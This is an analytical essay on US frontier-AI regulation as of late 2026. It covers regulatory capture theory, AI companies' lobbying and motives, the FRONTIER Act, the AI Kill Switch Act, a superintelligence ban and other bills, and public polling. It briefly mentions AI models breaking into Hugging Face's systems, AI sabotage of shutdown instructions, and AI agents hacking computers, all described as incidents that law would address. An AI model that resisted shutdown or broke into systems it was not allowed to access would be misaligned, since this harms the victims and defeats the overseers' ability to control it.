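The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. He therefore thought regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, was normal. A rule that keeps newcomers out can benefit existing firms more than a subsidy, which attracts newcomers who want a share. Each customer loses too little to fight the rule, while each firm gains enough to pay for lobbyists. Stigler found, for example, that American states in the 1930s tended to set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways faced less competition from them.

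Bruce Yandle, then at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it removed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could satisfy both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral argument. In AI, the Baptists would be researchers who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be large developers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made roughly this charge against Amodei's November outline. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. A company with this motive would probably ask for rules that impose high fixed costs, require newcomers to get licences and exempt few small firms.

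A company might also want to be careful but be unable to do so alone without falling behind its competitors. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1973 about ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, even though many would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one. Frontier AI companies are in a somewhat similar position. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A company in this position can be expected to ask for rules that bind all its close competitors equally and for evaluators that none of them can choose, and to accept exemptions for firms too small to compete with it.

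The companies' leaders may also be frightened of the technology. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and people can build a dangerous technology because they expect someone less careful to build it otherwise. Mowshowitz, a critic of these companies, says that their published risk reports often contain facts that embarrass them. It is hard to see why a company would publish those facts only to keep out competitors. If fear is the motive, these leaders should want a stop order that works quickly, low thresholds, and rules that officials can tighten as models improve, and they should want stricter state laws to remain in place.

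### A hypothetical compliance bill

Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A firm with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.04% of it. A firm with $200 million would pay 10%, which might be enough to drive it out of the market, as Le Pogam fears.

If firms with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, the small firm pays nothing and the large firm still pays 0.04% of its revenue. The worst-placed firm is one that has just crossed that threshold and pays 4%, which is unpleasant but probably survivable. The exemption therefore removes most of the advantage the large firm had gained over small ones.

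Anthropic's June framework has a similar exemption, but the framework also covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A young company with $200 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending would therefore have to comply if it trained a very large model. It could afford the $20 million, which would be 10% of its revenue but less than 2% of its research budget. Still, large developers have most reason to fear this kind of start-up, and the exemption wouldn't help it.

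### Checking the drafts

The exemption counts against the idea that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors. So does letting evaluators certify themselves, because a company that wanted to burden others would be unlikely to make evaluation so cheap. But Stigler's theory also covers other benefits an industry might seek, including protection from costly regulation. The October draft would replace several state laws with one federal law, give the Commerce Department no way to raise standards for evaluators, and make a stop order hard to get. It would therefore protect Anthropic more from costly regulation than from competitors.

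The October draft also fits badly with a wish to bind competitors. Bullock asked whether Anthropic, which presumably trusts itself to pick good auditors, trusts OpenAI to do the same. He expects that, without licensing, auditors will compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A company that wanted its competitors held to a high standard should have noticed this. The November outline fits much better. Anthropic has made itself wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones, and it wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. A company would behave this way if it wanted to be more careful than it could be alone without losing ground to competitors.

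Sincere fear also fits the November outline, but it fits the October proposal only if part of the fear was about the government. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic was more afraid of rules enforced against Anthropic than of a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. This seems the best explanation of the clauses on stop orders, given what had happened to the company that June. It doesn't explain why licences for evaluators were missing, because licences issued by an independent body would have given the President little extra power over Anthropic.

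The weight the October draft deserves depends on its purpose. Cimino said it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted and that some ideas, such as pacing, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for. He has a point, and the draft is probably better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than an essay, since members of Congress could have introduced it the next day. Amodei wrote the November outline when stronger rules had become more likely anyway, so he gave up less by asking for them. The delayed training run is harder to dismiss because the delay hurts the company whether or not Congress acts.

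### Did the railways write their own regulation?

Historians have argued for decades about an earlier case, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the first independent regulatory commission in the US federal government to oversee the railways. The traditional account was that angry farmers and merchants forced the act on the railways. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko claimed that the railways themselves had been the most important advocates of federal regulation.

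The railways had formed pools, dividing traffic or revenue to keep prices up, but members kept cheating by offering secret discounts, and price wars broke out again. States were also passing their own rate laws. Kolko used the letters and public statements of railway executives to argue that many of them came to want a federal law that would steady prices and protect them from the states. AI companies that ask for one national standard resemble these railways.

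The text of the act fits his argument poorly, though. It banned pools, which the railways most wanted to protect. It also restricted the practice of charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line, which many railways did because they faced competition on long routes and none on short ones. And the Supreme Court had already ruled in the Wabash case of 1886 that states couldn't regulate interstate rates, so the railways needed less protection from the states by the time the act passed.

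In 1989, Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast tested the question by comparing how members of Congress had voted with the economic interests in the places they represented, including railways and both short-distance and long-distance shippers. They concluded that no single interest had captured the act. It was a compromise between a House bill hostile to the railways and a milder Senate bill, and the winners included short-distance shippers and some railways. Votes don't show what railway executives privately wanted, so Kolko could be right about what their letters show even if he was wrong about who got what they wanted from the act.

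In 1892, after the act had passed, the railway president Charles Perkins wanted to get rid of the commission. His lawyer, Richard Olney, who soon became Attorney General, advised him to keep it. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". A company can therefore fail to stop a regulator and later find it useful, so initial opposition doesn't guarantee that the regulator will avoid capture.

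Nobody can repeat the voting test for frontier AI yet. Congress hasn't voted on the FRONTIER Act, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against, so there is no split vote to compare with the interests in each district.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies' lobbying spending is a useful check on what they ask for in public. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying and Meta spent more than $26 million, although Meta lobbies on much besides AI. Trade groups also lobby, and one of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.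 The estimate is therefore more an economic forecast than a measurement of what state laws cost.

The industry is more clearly divided in its election spending. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI and supports a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The fund's first target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into the midterms and then took back $25 million, which Mowshowitz reads as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground.

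Large developers funded opposing sides on regulation, and some spent heavily to stop it. If regulation were mainly a way for them to keep newcomers out, they should have funded the same side. Anthropic's donation is evidence that it wants some rules, but we can't tell from it which rules. In the same year that the company supported candidates who favoured safeguards, it asked Congress to displace the safeguards that three states had already passed.

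## Proposals from legislators, the White House and campaigners

Several bills before Congress would let federal officials stop a company from developing or using a frontier model. None had become law by early December 2026. President Trump prefers voluntary agreements with AI companies, while some legislators and campaigners want to ban the most advanced systems.

The table compares four proposals from members of Congress. The details of the FRONTIER Act come from the text introduced in July, and those of the shutdown bill come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Sanders and Casar briefly summarize their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, which its sponsors announced in Representative Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

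| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main power | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced development, review later models | Stop dangerous models in an emergency |
| Holder | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | New cabinet-level agency | Not yet specified |
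| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened | None needed | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Who must approve | The Secretary alone, after consulting an Under Secretary | The Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Congress, by passing the act | Not yet specified |
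| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No end date | Permanent ban; pause until the agency has rules | Not yet specified |
| Challenge | Hearing at the department, then a federal court | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | Not in the summary | "Due process", without details |
| State law | Blocks state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides open-records laws for companies' reports | Not in the summary | States can be stricter |
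| Status, December 2026 | Introduced 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it | Introduced 23 July; in committee | Introduced in both chambers in September | Outline of 19 November |

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It counts as large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

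Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it, and register before developing or running a frontier model. Registration is less strict than a licence because a company only has to file a statement and pay a fee, and the bill gives the department no grounds for refusing it.

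The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand. However, if somebody learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computation, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead have the Secretary of Homeland Security redefine every year which companies and systems it covers. Biometric Update reports that under a 2025 bill that would put the Energy Department in charge, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The FRONTIER Act's rule seems the hardest of these to defend, since training is likely to become more efficient.

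### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The annual auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. If a company promised to test once a year whether its models could help someone make bioweapons, and did so, it would pass the audit, but a verifier could still conclude that once a year was not often enough.

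The bill defines safeguards as good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 20,000 people (20 expected deaths) might well pass if it would probably save 100 lives through better medical diagnoses. Many people would reject that trade, either because they care more about avoiding disasters than about averages or because the people at risk never agreed to it. The bill leaves the judgment to the verifiers and to the new Under Secretary of Commerce who licenses them.

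A verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the department at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad report. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it planned to fix, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on the plan. The verifier couldn't order the company to do anything, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

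Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, largely because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Verifiers can change their tests as models change, whereas Congress might take years to amend a law. The arrangement depends on verifiers being willing to displease the developers that choose them. To get a licence, verifiers must first show that they are independent of the AI industry. They can lose it if a model they approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the problem and recommended a fix, so they have good reason to record their doubts. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits, so losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for carelessness.

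### How an emergency order would work

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary judgment that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and serves the developer with a provisional order on 1 March. Normally the Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if there is no time. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing at the department, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If the company asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide.

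The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings by then. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as the facts supported a new finding. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

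Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A judge in Washington, D.C., could then overturn the final order if it were arbitrary or unlawful, but couldn't substitute her own view of the danger. So if the Secretary let the provisional order expire in April, the developer might never get an ordinary court to rule on whether it had been lawful. The Secretary couldn't issue the same order again unless the facts had materially changed, but losing 45 days would still hurt a company whose closest competitors were only a few months behind.

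The clause that makes these orders the only federal way to stop a model on such grounds expressly covers the President, and a company could sue if he tried another way. He would still have a lot of influence, because he can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, who can overrule the Under Secretary. He could also restrict a model on other grounds, such as trade policy. But he could no longer claim an imminent catastrophe without giving written reasons, accepting a time limit and eventually facing a judge.

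The choice of department also matters because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary the only official who could stop a model for catastrophic risk. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Secretary's family had influenced his decisions on chip exports.

### Trahan's revision and the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside verification or incident reports. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules, although a state's case would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation.

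Many supporters of federal rules disliked this bargain. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the bill's June predecessor the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption of state law made it harmful on balance. Keith reports that Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, told a Washington panel that a three-year block on state laws, which that draft included, would be "a lifetime in AI".

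Trahan's revision, which she summarized on 19 November, would leave more protective state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she also wants broader incident reporting, plus disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She had not published the new text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

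Courts will probably have to decide which laws count as more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than a 72-hour one. But if a state gave companies 15 days and made them report many more kinds of incident, companies would need a court ruling to know which rule applied, or would have to follow both. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested at the same panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts in the usual way. That might give companies nearly a single standard, though a stricter one than most of them want.

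Fiefia's position is closer to the July bill than his criticism suggests. He said states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The bill's exceptions would preserve much of that state control. However, he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, whose provisions on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers cover an area the July bill would take away from states.

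### A ban with a new department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence enforce its ban. The department would monitor frontier systems from development onward, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

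The ban's reach depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Existing models might qualify if they are compared with an average person, and the department could then have to start by destroying products that millions of people use. If the standard is instead the best specialist in every field, the ban might take effect too late. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria in the bill, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorization. If that criterion alone were enough, the models that broke into Hugging Face would already count as superintelligent under the bill.

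Advanced AI development would pause until the department was running and had rules for reviewing models. Presidents can often weaken a new agency they dislike by leaving its top posts empty. Here, empty posts would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted development to resume would have to set up the department first.

Common Dreams reports that Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. To address this, Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements and use export controls. But the American pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined, so whether it makes sense depends on how far behind foreign developers are and how soon their governments would agree. The sponsors do not estimate either in their summary.

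### Shutdown orders, outlines and charters

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut these systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after an incident, such as an unintended action by an AI system that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Sabotage by an AI system of a lawful instruction to shut down would also count as an incident, even if nobody got hurt.

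The power is easier to trigger than the FRONTIER Act's in that respect, but officials could use it only after something had gone wrong. The safeguards for companies are weaker. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't reply within five days. The company could go straight to a federal appeals court, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for a final order. But a shutdown order would have no expiry date.

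Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, have outlined a SAFE AI Act. They want safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority, and would leave states free to go further. Beyer says they are still seeking comments on the text. Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a different proposal, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead model testing.

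Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar ban, plans a Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, and punish company employees who release unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency as well as a ban. The heads of independent agencies traditionally serve fixed terms, and the President can't dismiss them merely for disagreeing with him, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing that protection.

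Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the fullest licensing scheme. Under the framework she released on 1 October, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. They would have to reapply every ten years. The framework would also put union and public-interest representatives on company boards and keep AI companies out of search and social media. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company".

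Having Congress vote on each large company would give every AI company a strong reason to court individual members. American states had this problem in the nineteenth century, when legislatures granted many corporate charters one by one. Most eventually let any company that met general conditions incorporate, partly to reduce favouritism and bribery.

### What the White House offers instead

Executive orders direct federal agencies, so Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews can't by itself force a private company to hand over a model. In *United States*, Tam includes a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the September accord among the administration's voluntary, industry-led measures. Companies may still feel that declining is risky, because the administration controls export permissions and government contracts.

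The White House accord of 29 September created no legal power either. Its signatories included Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left room for future regulation and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported. The appointment doesn't add to the government's power over AI companies, because a president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but needs Congress to create new ones. The force's influence will therefore depend on which agencies follow its lead.

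These arrangements suit a president because he can change them without a vote, he doesn't have to publish reasons, and the people who run them answer to him. But Trump's distaste for regulation would explain them about as well as a wish for control would. AP reports that he has bristled at anything that might slow an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market.

His administration has been more forceful with the states. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His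 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it probably helped defeat the bill. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws.

### Committees defend their territory

A bill's choice of department helps determine which congressional committee handles it. The AI Kill Switch Act amends the Homeland Security Act and went to the House Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to the Commerce Department, and reports on emergency orders would go to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers. A committee that oversees an agency can question the agency's head and rewrite its powers, so chairs have a reason to prefer agencies they already oversee. The choices also have practical reasons, since Commerce already runs export controls and Homeland Security has an agency that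 deals with cyberattacks.

The fight over a select committee is better evidence that territory matters. A select committee is a panel that a chamber sets up for one subject, outside its permanent committees. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for one on AI on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper raised the idea with both candidates for Democratic leader, arguing that such a committee would "complement the work" of existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

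Current and incoming committee chairs were less enthusiastic about the proposed select committee. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chair, wanted to see the details. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions.

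Chris Van Hollen, who supports a joint committee on AI, lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. The chairs may be right that a new panel would cause delay, since it would need members, staff and rules before it could start work. But AI bills already pass through several committees, any of which can hold them up, and Hickenlooper complained that three years of discussion had produced very little.

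### What campaigners and employees ask for

Campaigners can ask for more than legislators can, because they don't have to find the votes for a proposal or run the agency it creates. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

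Most organized requests have been more moderate. On 16 September 2026, a coalition of groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they described the dangers as "plausibly existential". They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to add their own rules, but not for a ban. They called these demands a minimum, so some may want much more.

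In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would do little for employees who want to raise such concerns. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. But an employee who knew that her company was ignoring its safety framework might have no incident to report, and the bill wouldn't protect her from being fired.

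### The case for creating no new authority

Trade groups mostly argue for a single national standard rather than against all oversight. A better argument against a new authority is that existing law already provides ways to address harm. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime, people who suffer harm can sue, and states have already asked a court to halt OpenAI's testing. If the law has gaps, Congress can fill them without creating an official who can stop a model. Crowell & Moring describes two such bills, Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

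Courts also know more than an AI authority would, because they usually judge harm that has already happened and hear evidence from both sides. An AI authority would have to predict what a poorly understood system might do. Its officials would expect much more blame for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful product, so they would tend to delay too much. Patients might wait longer for a treatment that a model could have helped find, and most would never know it. Every later administration would also inherit the power to stop a company's products, and some would be tempted to use it against companies they disliked.

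This argument is persuasive for ordinary harms but much weaker for very large ones, because a company can't pay damages larger than its assets, and a lawsuit after an engineered pandemic wouldn't help the people who died. Congress has also exempted one existing power, export controls, from most ordinary judicial review, and the administration used those controls against Anthropic in June. Without a law designed for AI, officials in a real emergency would probably use such powers again, with fewer limits than the FRONTIER Act would impose.

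### The votes in the next Congress

Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 18 November, House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post, which should help him next year if the bill hasn't passed by then. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, but they signed on to the July version.

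Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats will have 56 seats, so they would need four Republicans. Wiblin considers this achievable in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. It takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats will have at least 259, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

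Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protections and kill switches might attract that much support. Legislators could also attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. Members of both parties were already trying to add chip export controls to that bill in November. Provisions added this way usually get less debate of their own, and many members would vote for the defence bill mainly to fund the armed forces.

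## What the public agrees to, and on what grounds

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more strictly, according to the large polls of autumn 2026, but the pollsters mostly asked about regulation or safety in general. Hardly anyone has asked the public whether a named official should be able to stop a particular company's product, as the bills in Congress would allow.

### What the autumn polls asked

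The table compares five polls. The Quinnipiac question comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the poll's dates and sample come from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The Harvard CAPS/Harris row draws on MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), the Navigator row on Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AP-NORC row on the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and the University of Southern California (USC) row on Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026).

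| Pollster | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Voters, published 2 October | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% want it |
| Navigator | Americans, early October | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
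| USC | 2,980 Americans, October | Whether the government does enough to regulate AI | 76% say too little |
| AP-NORC | Adults, before the midterms | The pace of AI development | 64% say too fast |

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States had to compete and to develop it faster than China. They preferred to slow it down, and wanted companies and government to share the responsibility. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose to slow down. The two polls conflict less than they seem to, because Quinnipiac's option to stop is closer to a pause than to a permanent ban.

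Over the past year, public interest in AI policy has grown much faster than support for regulation. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The share of people who put AI among their top five issues for the President and Congress tripled from 7% to 21%, with most of the rise after August. AI still ranked only level with crime and taxes, and far behind inflation and the cost of living at 61%.

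Many people also supported strong powers before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the summer's best-known incident. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, came out on 13 July, three days before the disclosure. It found that 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system. The breach may have made people care more about the question, but it can't explain that level of support.

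### How the wording changes the answer

In early March 2026, Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens at about the same time and found a large gap in the other direction, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate it. A Republican president runs that government, so some Democrats were probably also judging him.

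Answers about the danger depend just as much on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about the level of risk in October, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both figures may be right, since a person can be somewhat concerned about an outcome she thinks unlikely, but campaigners and lobbyists will quote whichever figure suits their case.

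Campaign groups also run polls. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of 2,000 adults said AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, a requirement close to licensing. But in the published results, this question follows one about whether AI could be used to develop biological weapons or blackmail users. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just thought about some of the worst cases.

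Describing a review as "independent" seems to increase public support for it. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy and research group, in which 68% supported a "formal review process" created by the government. Different samples and answer options may account for part of the gap. Still, both descriptions could easily refer to the same office, since a review needs government backing to delay a release.

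Public support can also be conditional. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. It reports that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI and that 70% want states to keep some authority. But that 70% includes the half of all respondents who would let states act only until Congress passes federal rules. Those respondents might accept the FRONTIER Act's original limits on state law, which would come with federal rules. Only 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, so the poll supports Trahan's revision less than the 70% figure suggests.

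### Surveys in other countries

TechRound reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, found 89% support in Britain for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) presents this as a sign that the British government's move away from regulation goes against public opinion.

In February 2026, Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that Australians' most popular approach to AI was a balance between safety and innovation. When the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones. Many of them would presumably have chosen the balance if it had still been available. The report also found that only 9% of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute.

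Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, drawing on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that Southeast Asians trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. An Indonesian who trusts his government's officials and a German who distrusts AI companies could therefore both support regulation, but only the Indonesian would have a reason to give those officials wide discretion.

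### Would people accept a particular stop order?

The closest results are from Verasight, where 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system, and the AI Policy Institute's June survey, where 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI. Verasight's question did not name an official who would hold the authority. The company itself could control an off switch, so the 86% may include people who would never let an official use it.

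Nobody knows how many people would support the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders if a pollster described them accurately. Some would object to giving the power to the Secretary of Commerce, some to waiting up to 45 days for a judge, and others to the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, which they might think is far too high.

Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about safety standards, adding "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so most of them saw this as a benefit. A better question would mention a loss they would mind, such as a medical tool reaching patients a year later or their employer having to stop using certain software.

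Climate policy researchers have run the kind of experiment that research on AI policy needs. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical climate agreements and asked which they preferred. The agreements varied at random in their cost to households, the countries taking part, the penalties and the body that would check compliance. Support fell as the cost rose. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could also estimate how much each one affected support.

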